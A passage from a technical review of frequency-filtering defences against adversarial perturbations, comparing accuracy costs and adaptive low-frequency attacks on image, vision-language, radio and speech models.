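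Raju and Lipasti tested blurring on 40 stop signs, using stickers designed to fool the undefended classifier. Without blurring, the attack succeeded on 90 per cent of the signs. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours in a 3 × 3 window reduced this to 87.5 per cent, a difference of one sign, and a 5 × 5 window reduced it to 67.5 per cent.

The same 5 × 5 blur worked much better on the output of the network's first layer. The attack then succeeded on only 17.5 per cent of the signs, although accuracy on clean signs fell from 100 to 87.5 per cent. The stickers had produced sharp spikes in that layer's output, with plenty of high-frequency energy. A network's first layer can strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, so a perturbation that looks ordinary in the input may stand out in that layer's output.

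*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* uses wavelets at six scales to compare ordinary pieces of photographs with printed patches and clothing that hide people from a detector. Both the patches and the clothing had larger amplitudes than the photographs at the five finest scales. At the coarsest scale, the patches were similar to the photographs, but patches designed for an adversarially trained detector had larger amplitudes at all six scales.

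These patterns differ in strength from ordinary images across nearly the whole spectrum, so no single band isolates them. The defence in the paper finds regions with unusually large amplitudes and blurs only those, which a band filter can't do. Against adaptively designed patches, an adversarially trained detector had an average precision, a standard detection score, of 55.46 per cent. Adding a defence based on JPEG compression lowered it to 52.59 per cent, while finding and blurring the high-amplitude regions raised it to 88.00 per cent.

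### Why there is no single adversarial spectrum

The most damaging ℓ2 perturbation for a linear model is a multiple of the model's weights. Those weights can have any spectrum, so the perturbation can too. We therefore cannot tell which frequencies hold a perturbation's energy if we know only that it is adversarial.

Even for one model, the attacker has some choice over the perturbation's frequencies. Suppose that half of the largest possible effect is enough to change the answer. The attacker then needs only half the permitted norm in the direction of the weights, which uses a quarter of the permitted energy. The attacker could put the other three quarters into any pattern perpendicular to the weights, making the perturbation look high-frequency or low-frequency without changing its effect on the model.

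An attacker can similarly choose which frequencies to perturb when attacking a neural network. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested PGD confined to either low or high frequencies on models that process both images and text, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and both versions were highly effective.

If the attack is fixed, a defender can measure the perturbations' spectrum and calculate how much of their energy a filter removes. If the spectrum is flat, as Yin and colleagues found with ordinary training, a filter that keeps 16 × 16 of the 32 × 32 frequencies removes 75 per cent of the energy.

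That figure can't be assumed to hold for a new attack, or even for the same attack on a new model. Defenders often retrain the classifier on filtered images, as in the Alibaba contest entry, and retraining changes the gradients that the attack follows. When Huang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images filtered to 16 × 16 frequencies, the new perturbations lay mainly inside that square. A defender relying on the original measurement would still expect the filter to remove 75 per cent of their energy, but the filter would let most of it through.

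## What the filter costs in accuracy

A filter that removes part of the perturbation also removes part of the image. A classifier needs the parts that differ between classes, and those may have very little energy. Removing them could therefore reduce accuracy even if the filter keeps most of the image's energy, contrary to the assumption in the energy account.

### Energy and information about the label

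In a four-pixel example, one class contains the image (11, 9, 11, 9) and the other contains (9, 11, 9, 11). Each image has an energy of 404, with 400 at frequency 0 and 4 at the highest frequency. A filter that keeps only frequency 0 keeps 99 per cent of the energy but turns both images into (10, 10, 10, 10), so a classifier can only guess. A filter that removes only frequency 0 keeps 1 per cent of the energy and leaves (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1), which are easy to tell apart.

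In real data, both bands usually contain some information about the class, along with unrelated variation. Suppose a low-frequency coefficient averages 2 in one class and −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 20 within each class, and a high-frequency coefficient has the same averages but a standard deviation of 1. If the values are normally distributed and the classes are equally common, the most accurate classifier using either coefficient alone predicts the class from that coefficient's sign.

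| Coefficient | Average energy | Share of energy | Best accuracy from it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequency | 20² + 2² = 404 | 98.8% | 54% |
| High frequency | 1² + 2² = 5 | 1.2% | 97.7% |

Variation within a class raises a coefficient's energy but makes the coefficient less useful for classification. Parseval's identity doesn't involve the labels, so it can't separate this variation from the difference between the classes.

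Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, found a similar pattern in photographs. They trained a small convolutional network on Tiny ImageNet after projecting the images onto some of their principal components. Accuracy was 45 per cent with the highest-variance components, which together explained 90 per cent of the variance, and 55 per cent with the lowest-variance components, which explained only 20 per cent. Principal components are not Fourier bands, but the high-variance ones tend to be smooth in photographs. The pattern did not hold for datasets of objects without backgrounds.

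### What a network can learn from each band

Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on severely filtered photographs to see how much the models could still learn. Accuracy was above 30 per cent with a low-pass filter that left only blobs of colour, and about 50 per cent with a high-pass filter that left only detail people can barely see. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would score 0.1 per cent.

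In *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Zhang, Luo and colleagues trained MobileNetV1, a compact convolutional network, from scratch on ImageNet images filtered to keep one ring of the frequency spectrum at a time, each 15 units wide. Every ring out to a radius of 120 gave accuracy above 50 per cent, compared with 73.2 per cent for complete images. Most classes were about equally easy to recognise in every ring, and the researchers conclude that different bands hold redundant information. This redundancy helps explain why a network can lose most of its input frequencies and still classify well.

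Low frequencies carry more information per coefficient. A network trained only on a disc of radius 10, which contains about 320 of the 50,176 coefficients in a 224 × 224 image, reached 52.0 per cent accuracy. Training on the ring from radius 105 to 120 gave 52.8 per cent, but that ring contains about 8,750 coefficients.

Even so, the energy a filter removes is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost. In the same experiments, accuracy after retraining was 72.1 per cent both when the filter removed all frequencies beyond radius 65 and when it removed all frequencies within radius 10. The first filter removes little energy, while the second removes the average brightness, which usually accounts for more than half of a photograph's energy. The second also removes about half of the remaining energy, if energy per coefficient falls as 1/r².

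### The price of a low-pass front end

Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model behind a low-pass filter that kept the central 15 × 15 of 32 × 32 frequencies, or 22 per cent, and an ImageNet model behind one that kept 45 × 45 of 224 × 224, or 4 per cent. They tested both models on clean images and on images with common corruptions, averaging over five levels of severity.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, low-pass | ImageNet, no filter | ImageNet, low-pass |
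|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 92.4% | 76.2% | 70.8% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% | 57.2% | 40.3% |
| Altered contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% | 44.5% | 34.7% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 90.6% | 50.2% | 58.0% |
| Average over all corruptions | 77.3% | 83.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% |

The filter lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 on ImageNet. It helped with blur, which mostly damages high frequencies that the filtered model doesn't use. Fog and altered contrast mostly affect low frequencies. On ImageNet, the filter lowered accuracy in fog by about 17 points, three times the loss on clean images, so the drop in clean accuracy would understate the loss for an outdoor camera.

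A high-pass filter had the opposite effect in fog. Yin and colleagues tested one on ImageNet that removed less than 1 per cent of the frequencies, including the average brightness. Accuracy in fog rose from 57.2 to 64.6 per cent, while clean accuracy fell only from 76.2 to 75.0 per cent. Although this filter removed most of the energy, it reduced accuracy less than a filter that kept most of it.

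### Fixed and retrained models

A defender can put a filter in front of an existing classifier or train a new classifier on filtered images. Zhang, Luo and colleagues compared these two approaches for MobileNetV1 on ImageNet. The existing classifier had been trained on unfiltered images, and they trained a new classifier for each filter.

| Largest frequency kept | Fixed model | Retrained model |
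|---|---|---|
| All | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| 85 | 69.4% | 72.5% |
| 65 | 63.1% | 72.1% |
| 45 | 53.1% | 70.6% |
| 25 | 29.3% | 66.5% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 52.0% |

At a radius of 25, the fixed model lost 43.9 points of accuracy. Retraining recovered 37.2 of them, so the missing information can account for at most 6.7 points. The fixed model lost the rest because it had never learned to classify blurred images.

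The difference was even larger for high-pass filters. When the filter removed everything within radius 25, the fixed model scored 4.3 per cent and the retrained one 70.6 per cent. Tests on a fixed model can therefore make low frequencies seem necessary when another network could work without them.

Dziedzic, Paparrizos and colleagues (2019), in *Band-limited Training and Inference for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that networks did best when the same share of frequencies was discarded in testing as in training. Their method discards high frequencies from the input and inside every convolutional layer, mainly to save memory and computation. Accuracy fell when the test filter discarded more frequencies than the training filter, and also when it discarded fewer, even though the network then had more information. A defender who trains a model behind a filter should not expect to improve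 its clean accuracy by removing the filter.

Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, looked for the frequencies a trained model depends on. They trained VGG11, an older convolutional network, on greyscale images from five ImageNet classes and froze its weights. For each image, they learned a mask that multiplies each Fourier coefficient by its own factor. The training objective penalised large factors and any change in the model's loss, so each mask kept only a few frequencies. The masked images looked like meaningless textures to people, but the model classified them as well as the originals. When they kept only the frequencies a mask had removed, people could recognise the images, but the model's accuracy dropped by about 45 per cent.

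These masks are weaker evidence about the information in the image because some of the information about the label may have come from the masks themselves. The researchers used the correct label to fit each mask, and a linear classifier could identify the class from the masks alone. A defender doesn't know the label of a new image, so they could not build such a mask for it.

### Current vision models

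Large models trained on varied data can tolerate blurring much better than MobileNetV1, even without retraining. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large vision transformer trained to match images with text. Its accuracy on distorted images from 16 broad categories was 78 per cent without a filter. Shrinking the images to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarging them again reduced accuracy to 75 per cent, and a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels reduced it to 72 per cent.

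The shrunken images retain about 8 per cent of the original frequencies. The fixed MobileNetV1 lost at least 20 points of accuracy with filters of about that width, but it was sorting images into 1,000 classes. The easier task with the shrunken images may explain part of the difference, since telling apart broad categories such as "car" and "bird" depends less on fine detail.

Tests on finer distinctions suggest that filtering can reduce accuracy more. In *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026), strong low-pass filtering made fine-grained classification accuracy collapse, while high-pass filters of the same sizes lowered it gradually. Weak low-pass filtering slightly improved accuracy, perhaps because it removed noise but left the important edges in the 518 × 518 images.

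The model also affects how much information is available at high frequencies. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026) removed all frequencies below 32 cycles per image from 11 datasets. They kept each vision model fixed and trained a linear classifier on its output, using 16 filtered images per class.

| Fixed model | Accuracy on high frequencies alone | As a share of its clean accuracy |
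|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 56.1% | 65% |
| DINOv2 | 49.5% | 60% |
| SigLIP | 44.7% | 54% |
| CLIP | 36.7% | 49% |

The two DINO models learned from images alone, while SigLIP and CLIP learned from images paired with text. A low-pass filter would discard the band that gave DINOv3 an accuracy of 56.1 per cent. The low frequencies may contain much of the same information, however, so the filter would not necessarily reduce DINOv3's accuracy more than CLIP's.

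For some tasks, removing the frequencies with the most energy improves accuracy. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images in which fine patterns matter more than shapes, such as tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They removed the lowest cosine frequencies from both training and test images and trained a new ResNet-50 for each filter. Accuracy rose by up to 10 per cent, and on tissue samples it went from 84 to 88 per cent. They attribute the improvement to removing background features such as shading and camera effects, which had drawn the network away from more reliable detail. On CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, accuracy rose by only 0.6 per cent.

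Şirin and colleagues got less consistent results from pretrained models on which they trained only a linear layer. On images of ground, removing a few of the lowest frequencies improved DINOv2's accuracy by up to 1.5 per cent and hardly affected DINOv3's, but sharply reduced CLIP's.

### Choosing the cut-off

Choosing a cut-off by the share of spectral energy it keeps can lower accuracy more than discarding a fixed share of coefficients. Such a rule might take the smallest radius that keeps 95 per cent of the energy of clean images. Dziedzic and colleagues tried a rule of this kind inside a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, citing Parseval's theorem to define the energy. Keeping 80, 90 or 95 per cent of the energy in each layer gave accuracies of 69.5, 83.4 and 89.0 per cent. Discarding half of the coefficients in every layer gave 92.3 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for the unfiltered network.

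The number of coefficients kept by the energy rule changed during training, and Dziedzic and colleagues blame these changes for part of the accuracy loss. With a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100, the two rules gave similar results. The experiment shows that retaining a high share of the energy does not guarantee high accuracy, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a single filter at the input.

The linear model suggests a better criterion. Let μ be the share of the margin that survives filtering, where the margin is the model's score in favour of the correct class:

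μ = (w·Px) / (w·x).

The filter multiplies the distance to the decision boundary by μ/√ρ, where ρ is the share of the weights' energy in the retained band. It therefore makes ℓ2-bounded attacks harder, even for an adaptive attacker, when μ > √ρ. The share of the image's energy that the filter keeps does not appear in this condition.

For example, if an image has cosine coefficients (30, 4, 2, 0.5), from lowest to highest frequency, and a model weights them by (0, 1, 1, 2), the model's margin on that image is 0 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

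| Coefficients kept | Image energy kept | Margin kept (μ) | Sensitivity kept (√ρ) | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 97.8% | 0% | 0% | None, as the score is always 0 |
| First two | 99.5% | 57% | 41% | 4.00 |
| First three | 99.97% | 86% | 58% | 4.24 |
| All four | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.86 |

The best filter removes only the last coefficient. A defender who aimed to keep 95 per cent of the energy would keep only the first coefficient, and the model's accuracy would fall to chance. If the last weight were 0.2 instead of 2, the energy column would stay the same, but the unfiltered distance would be 4.27, so every filter in the table would make the model easier to attack.

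The same comparison works for one band at a time. If a band supplies a share m of the margin and a share s of the weights' energy (the squared sensitivity), removing it increases the distance when 1 − m > √(1 − s). When s is small, m must be less than about s/2. For an ℓ∞ budget on the pixels, the defender should instead compare the loss of margin with the fall in ‖Pw‖₁.

In a neural network, the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and the gradient of the margin replaces w. Retraining changes both, so a defender needs to train a model for each candidate cut-off and measure both again on a validation set. The defender should then choose a cut-off based on clean accuracy and on robust accuracy under an adaptive attack, and should include tests on fog or low contrast if the model will be used in those conditions.

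Chen and colleagues measured which filter widths gave the highest accuracy on attacked images, but their results cannot replace these tests because they used fixed networks and an attacker unaware of the filter. When they repeated the test on adversarially trained networks, accuracy levelled off at the network's unfiltered robust accuracy as the filter widened, rather than falling sharply, so a narrow filter helped much less.

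## What happens when the attacker moves the perturbation into the retained band

The energy account assumes that the attacker submits the same perturbation whether or not the model has a filter. An attacker who knows about the filter can confine the perturbation to the retained band, where the filter removes none of it. Giving up the other frequencies weakens the attack, leaving a fraction √ρ of the effect in the linear model. Researchers have been measuring this loss on real systems since 2018.

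### Searching among the low frequencies

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) studies attackers who cannot see inside a model and must find a perturbation by submitting many trial images. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 entries, and most random changes to them don't help the attacker. Guo and colleagues suspected that helpful changes were more common among the low frequencies.

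They first tested this by adding random noise of a fixed ℓ2 norm to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counting how often a ResNet-50's prediction changed. Noise spread over all frequencies was the least effective. The most effective noise used only about the lowest eighth of the cosine frequencies along each axis, or 1/64 of the total.

They then gave the attacker full access to the model and ran the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack, allowing it to perturb different shares of the frequencies. The last column of the table gives the linear model's prediction for a network that is equally sensitive at every frequency.

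| Share of frequencies available | Success rate | Size of perturbation, relative to the unrestricted attack | Size predicted for even sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1/64 | 100% | 1.6 | 8 |
| 1/256 | 95.5% | 2.4 | 16 |
| 1/1,024 | 56.0% | 2.4 | 32 |

When limited to 1/64 of the frequencies, the attack still succeeded on every image, with a perturbation only 1.6 times as large. In the linear model, this corresponds to a ρ of about 0.4, meaning that this band held about 40 per cent of the sensitivity that the attack could use. The same estimate fits the noise experiment. Random noise in this band would have a component along the gradient about √(0.4 × 64), or five, times as large as that of noise with the same norm spread over all frequencies. The last row of the table is harder to interpret because the attack failed on so many images.

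The highest-frequency wave in the 1/64 band repeats about 14 times across the image. The radius-28 mask from the Alibaba contest entry keeps waves that repeat up to 28 times, so it would let through almost all of a perturbation confined to the 1/64 band.

For attackers without access to the model, the restriction cut the number of trial images needed by a factor of two to four. One attack, which uses only the model's final decisions, needed a median of about 1,000 trial images on ImageNet. Guo and colleagues also fooled Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, with about 1,000 trial images.

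### The defences from the NeurIPS 2017 competition

Restricting an attack to low frequencies changes which frequencies it uses and also shrinks the space it searches. Sharma and colleagues separated these two effects with four masks on the perturbation's cosine frequencies: one kept the lowest frequencies, one the highest, one a middle band and one a random selection. In the main comparison, the low-frequency mask left the attacker 18.3 per cent of the components.

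Sharma and colleagues attacked the four best defences from a competition at NeurIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. Each defence put a preprocessor in front of several classifiers, and all four included the same adversarially trained network. The winner's preprocessor was a trained denoiser. The others resized and padded the image at random, applied geometric changes such as rotation and zoom, or replaced each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Sharma and colleagues placed each preprocessor in front of that network and attacked 1,000 images with the competition's ℓ∞ limit of 16/255.

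The attacker computed each perturbation for the network alone, without accounting for the preprocessor. Low-frequency perturbations still succeeded far more often than unrestricted ones against the four defended models. They succeeded as often with the winning denoiser as without it. The low-frequency mask also outperformed the other three masks in every setting, so a smaller search space can't explain its success.

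None of these preprocessors is a band filter, but one that retained the same components would do no better.

The best unrestricted perturbation is always at least as good as the best low-frequency one, because an unrestricted attacker can choose low frequencies too. A low-frequency attack can still do better, because an attack may not find the best perturbation, and the best perturbation for one model may not be the best for another. The results fit this explanation. With full access to the adversarially trained network, the low-frequency attack did better with one step but had no advantage after ten. Against NASNet, an undefended network, the restriction made the attack worse.

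The adversarially trained network was roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as the undefended one. Sharma and colleagues conclude that its apparent robustness relied on attackers using high frequencies.

This conclusion did not hold for CIFAR-10, where the best adversarially trained model of the time had no such weakness. The researchers attribute the exception to the size of the images, which are 32 pixels wide and so have few frequencies to choose from. The narrowest mask in their ImageNet tests kept 32 × 32 components, as many as a complete CIFAR-10 image has. Differences in training may also explain the exception. The CIFAR-10 model was trained on multi-step PGD attacks against itself, and Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against adversarially trained models lie mostly at low frequencies. The ImageNet model was trained largely on single-step perturbations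 made for other networks, which may have included few low-frequency ones.

Low-frequency perturbations also had a drawback for the attacker, because people could see them at 16/255 but could not see unrestricted perturbations with the same budget. At normal viewing distance, changes that alternate from pixel to pixel tend to average out, while a broad light or dark patch does not. Sharma and colleagues criticize the ℓ∞ norm for this reason, since it assigns the same size to both kinds of perturbation.

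Low-frequency perturbations are not always visible. Guo and colleagues describe theirs as imperceptible even in the narrowest band, which contained 1/64 of the frequencies. The root-mean-square change there was about two brightness levels out of 255.

### Whether low-frequency changes are larger

Some researchers have argued that low-frequency perturbations are inherently expensive. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, base this claim on a proposition about an image x and its perturbed version x′:

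‖x − x′‖₁ ≥ |X₀ − X₀′|,

where X₀ and X₀′ are the unscaled Fourier coefficients at frequency 0. They reason that changing the lowest frequency raises this lower bound on the size of the perturbation, while changing a high frequency does not. An attacker who wants a small perturbation should therefore prefer high frequencies.

The proposition is true, but the preference does not follow from it. The coefficient at frequency 0 is the sum of the entries, so the inequality says only that the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. The same argument works at every other frequency. With δ = x′ − x and D_k its unscaled coefficient at frequency k,

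|D_k| = |Σₙ δₙ e^(−2πikn/N)| ≤ Σₙ |δₙ| = ‖δ‖₁,

because each complex exponential has absolute value 1. A change to any frequency therefore raises the lower bound in the same way.

The choice of norm also matters, because the proposition uses ℓ1 while attacks are usually bounded in ℓ2 or ℓ∞. By Parseval's identity, changing a coefficient by a given amount produces a perturbation with the same ℓ2 norm at every frequency. For the same change in coefficient, the slowest and fastest waves also have equal ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. For example, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) both have an ℓ1 norm of 4, an ℓ2 norm of 2 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1.

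If moving to low frequencies puts the attacker at a disadvantage, the disadvantage must therefore come from the model's response or from people noticing the change. Wang and colleagues' experiments are more useful here than their proposition. They deleted one frequency at a time from CIFAR-10 images and recorded how much the score of the correct class changed. In adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks, nearly all the large changes came from low frequencies, while a naturally trained network also relied on higher ones. An attacker would lose more by moving to low frequencies against the natural network than against the robust ones, as Sharma and colleagues found on ImageNet.

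Wang and colleagues also report that four attacks changed CIFAR-10 images mostly at middle and high frequencies. But they measured each change relative to the image's own coefficient at that frequency, so even a perturbation of equal size at every frequency would produce this pattern.

### The cost of moving on CLIP

Nie and colleagues provide direct evidence that an attacker may need a much larger perturbation to do the same damage within the retained band. When they confined attacks on CLIP to low frequencies, the attacks needed an ℓ∞ budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks did at 2/255. That is eight times the budget and, if both attacks use the same fraction of their budgets, 64 times the energy. The low-frequency perturbations also produced obvious wavy patterns in the image.

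The attacker may need a larger budget partly because the band is narrow. Elsewhere in the same analysis, Nie and colleagues give frequencies 0 to 30 as an example of a low band. That band contains 5.6 per cent of the frequencies in an image 224 pixels square. Even if a model were equally sensitive at all frequencies, an attacker confined to it would need about four times the budget. If the comparison used this band, CLIP's greater sensitivity to higher frequencies would account for only the remaining factor of two.

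Nie and colleagues explain the cost by a conflict between gradients. During an attack, the direction that increased the damage pointed partly against the direction that would make the perturbation more low-frequency. An appendix gives a theoretical argument for this conflict. Let P be the low-pass filter, let Q = I − P be the projection onto the removed band, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's representation with respect to the pixels. The representations of an image and its filtered version usually differ, and the gradient of this difference is approximately QJᵀJQ(x + δ). The appendix then makes two assumptions. The perturbation lies almost entirely in the removed band, so Qδ ≈ δ, and it dominates the image there, so Q(x + δ) ≈ Qδ. Under these assumptions, a step that reduces the difference has an inner product with δ of about

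−δᵀQJᵀJQδ = −‖JQδ‖² ≤ 0,

so the step works against the perturbation.

The algebra is correct, but the first assumption is that the perturbation is already high-frequency. If the attacker has moved it into the retained band, Qδ = 0 and the inner product is zero, so the step does not tend to undo the perturbation. The argument explains why smoothing weakens an existing high-frequency perturbation, but not why a perturbation designed for low frequencies should be weak.

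The second assumption is also doubtful at small budgets. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 1/255, the perturbation's energy is at most 2.3. If the photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2, their variation has an energy of about 6,000. If 1 per cent of that were in the removed band, it would be about 60, more than the perturbation's total. The perturbation might still dominate after multiplication by J, because the attack aligns it with the directions to which the model is most sensitive, but the appendix does not establish this.

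Nie and colleagues use the same idea in their defence, Contrastive Spectral Rectification. It compares CLIP's representations of an image before and after a gradual low-pass filter. If their cosine similarity is below 0.85, the defence treats the image as adversarial. It then changes the pixels by up to 4/255, in three steps, to move the image's representation towards that of the filtered image and away from that of the original. PGD with a budget of 1/255 reduced CLIP's average accuracy over 16 datasets from 63.6 to 1.0 per cent. The defence raised it to 58.1 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent for a simple low-pass filter, and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.7 points.

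These are large gains, but the attacks targeted CLIP without the defence. Nie and colleagues varied the attacker's goal, for example by aiming for a particular wrong class or ignoring the labels. They describe no attack that takes gradients through the detector and the correction. A perturbation in the retained band would largely survive the filter, so the two representations might be too similar for the detector to trigger the correction.

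The results from Nie and colleagues indicate that stronger attacks exist. On scene-recognition datasets, their defended model scored 39.8 per cent on clean images and 43.8 per cent under PGD with a budget of 4/255. The attacker would have done better by leaving the images unchanged, which every budget permits. Nie and colleagues suggest that adversarial images carry information about the decision boundary, which their correction exploits. An adaptive attacker would try to avoid revealing that information.

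The defence lost most of its advantage when the attacker's goal changed. On ImageNet, its accuracy was about 60 per cent against attacks that pushed the image's representation away from its correct text label, compared with 46 per cent for a version of CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial images. Against attacks aimed at a particular wrong class, both scored between 45 and 47 per cent.

Nie and colleagues tested one attack that survives low-pass filtering. It adjusts the colours of the whole image, much as photo-editing software does, and has no fixed ℓ∞ budget. It reduced accuracy to 2.2 per cent without the defence and 3.7 per cent with it. They acknowledge that their assumption about frequencies fails for this attack.

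### Comparing CLIP with a vision-language model

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) appears to contradict the finding that low-frequency attacks are inefficient. Its experiment tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images, on 400 multiple-choice questions. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, PGD succeeded in 79.0 per cent of cases when confined to low frequencies, 82.3 per cent when confined to high frequencies and 81.3 per cent without a restriction. With 400 questions, a difference of about three points could easily be due to chance.

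The two findings are compatible if 8/255 is far more than an attacker needs. If the eightfold difference on CLIP holds at other budgets, a low-frequency attack at 8/255 would do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 1/255. Unrestricted PGD at 1/255 already reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.9 per cent to zero, so a low-frequency attack at 8/255 could be eight times less efficient and still succeed on almost every image. To measure the difference, researchers would have to lower the budget until the attacks began to fail.

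The success measures also differ. Nie and colleagues measured how far perturbations moved CLIP's representation, a distance that can keep growing after the answer has changed. The experiment on Qwen3-VL-2B counted successful attacks, and pushing an input further past the decision boundary does not raise that count.

The model's answers may also have been unstable before any attack. In the same series of experiments, random noise alone changed about half of them, whichever band it was in. If the answers really were that unstable, an attack in any band would have changed them easily. But in another test of Qwen3-VL-2B, shifting the image sideways or vertically changed the answer in only 6.2 per cent of trials, so the noise test may have inflated the number of changes.

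The width of the bands is also unknown, because the appendix that describes the attacks gives no cut-off. If the low band is broad, an attacker would seem to lose little by moving the perturbation into it.

At each step, the attack on Qwen3-VL-2B projected the perturbation onto the chosen band and then clipped it to the ℓ∞ budget. This order matters because clipping flattens the peaks of a smooth wave, which adds higher frequencies after the projection. The bands remained largely separate in the plotted spectra, but a strict low-pass filter would still have removed part of the "low-frequency" perturbations.

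Finally, the models may differ in which frequencies they are sensitive to. The ResNet-50 in Guo and colleagues' experiments had much of its sensitivity in the lowest frequencies, whereas CLIP responded most strongly to middle and high ones. Nobody has measured both CLIP and Qwen3-VL-2B with the same bands, budgets and success measure, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

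The comparison also weakens one argument for filtering. Nie and colleagues say that a low-frequency attack at 16/255 is too visible to be practical. Yet they used the same budget to test their defence on two vision-language models, LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, so a low-frequency attack of that size was within the limits of those tests.

### Radio signals

In radio, the attacker often loses little by keeping the perturbation inside the retained band. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the eavesdropper's filter has to pass the signal. The transmitter knows which frequencies the signal occupies, so it can infer roughly what the filter will keep.

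The attack modifies PGD by filtering the gradient at each step and limiting the perturbation to the parts of the signal that most influence the classifier. Without the defensive filter, it fooled the classifier on 92.8 per cent of signals, compared with 97.7 per cent for ordinary PGD with the same energy. With the filter, it still fooled the classifier on 90.2 per cent. The filter reduced its success rate by 2.7 points, compared with about 50 points for the standard attacks.

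Confining the attack to the retained band therefore made it about five points less effective without a filter and about 45 points more effective with one. The loss without a filter was small because the retained band contained 67.5 per cent of the frequencies. If a linear model were equally sensitive to every frequency, an attacker confined to that band would keep √0.675, or 82 per cent, of the effect.

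By their decibel figures, the filter removed only about 6 per cent of the perturbation's energy, assuming the signal's own energy was almost unchanged. Some loss is expected, because taking the sign of the filtered gradient creates new frequencies, and so does cutting the perturbation off abruptly in time.

Wen and colleagues also tried three other filter designs and two wider bandwidths, and the attack still fooled the classifier on at least 87.9 per cent of signals. They did not test a filter narrower than 135 kHz, which they treat as the minimum for receiving the signal intact. An eavesdropper could use a narrower filter, but would lose part of the signal along with the perturbation.

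Moving the perturbation into the signal's band can also interfere with the transmitter's own communication, because the intended recipient could filter out interference outside that band but not inside it. Wen and colleagues therefore limit how much of the signal they perturb to protect the quality of the communication.

### Speech and audible attacks

A defender can also try to make attacks easier to notice. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues took this approach to speech recognition in *Dompteur* (2021). They accept that attackers will find adversarial perturbations, but want people to be able to hear them. Otherwise, an attacker could hide a command to a voice assistant in music or speech without anyone in the room noticing.

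Their defence removes frequencies outside the main range of the human voice, along with sounds that people can't hear. Many of these sounds are too quiet to notice beside a louder sound at a nearby frequency, an effect that MP3 compression also exploits. They then train the speech recogniser on what remains, so that it learns to rely on audible sound. The set of inaudible sounds changes from moment to moment, so this part of the defence is not a fixed band filter. But for a given recording it has a similar purpose, to leave the attacker only the parts of the signal that a listener can hear.

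Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it and tried to evade it. The attacker could still make the system transcribe a chosen phrase, but the perturbations became clearly audible. A listening test with people recruited online supported this.

Robust accuracy, the usual measure, counts every successful attack within the budget, even one that people can easily hear. A defence that makes attacks audible without making them larger in the chosen norm could therefore look like a failure. A defence could also improve robust accuracy by forcing attackers to use larger perturbations that people still don't notice.

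### What a defender gains when the attack moves

A filter can prevent all attacks only if no perturbation within the retained band and the attacker's budget succeeds. The low-frequency attacks on ImageNet classifiers and the in-band attacks on radio classifiers show that one often does, even when the attacker can use only a small part of the spectrum.

Forcing the attacker to use larger perturbations is a more realistic aim, but it helps only if the attacker already needed a perturbation close to the limit. If a model fails at 1/255 and a filter makes the smallest successful perturbation eight times larger, the model is still vulnerable at 8/255. The same increase would protect a model that first fails at 2/255 from every attack below 16/255. A defender should therefore measure the smallest successful perturbation for each input, with and without the filter, using an attack that takes the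 filter into account. The ratio between the two sizes measures how much the filter helps, and the filter is sufficient for that input if the size with the filter exceeds the attacker's limit.

Making attacks more noticeable helps only if someone is there to notice them. A person may hear a strange noise before a voice assistant obeys a hidden command, but no one looks at most of the images an automated content filter processes, so even an obvious wavy pattern may go unseen. People who do look may not find the change suspicious, because low-frequency changes can appear as uneven lighting, a colour cast or slight blotchiness, which ordinary photographs also have. To show that a filter exposes attacks, researchers would need to test whether people can tell attacked inputs from ordinary ones under the system's operating conditions.

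## JPEG, added noise and diffusion purification, which do not obey the energy sum

A band filter obeys the energy split because it is an orthogonal projection, but many popular defences are not orthogonal projections. JPEG rounds frequency coefficients, added noise removes nothing, and diffusion purification redraws the image with a neural network. Parseval's identity still gives the image's energy before and after each step, but it no longer gives how much of the perturbation the step removes.

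### Rounding in JPEG

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and subtracts 128 from each brightness value, so that the values centre on zero. It then applies the orthonormal DCT to each block. Parseval's identity holds exactly up to this point, so a perturbation has the same energy in a block's 64 coefficients as in its 64 pixels.

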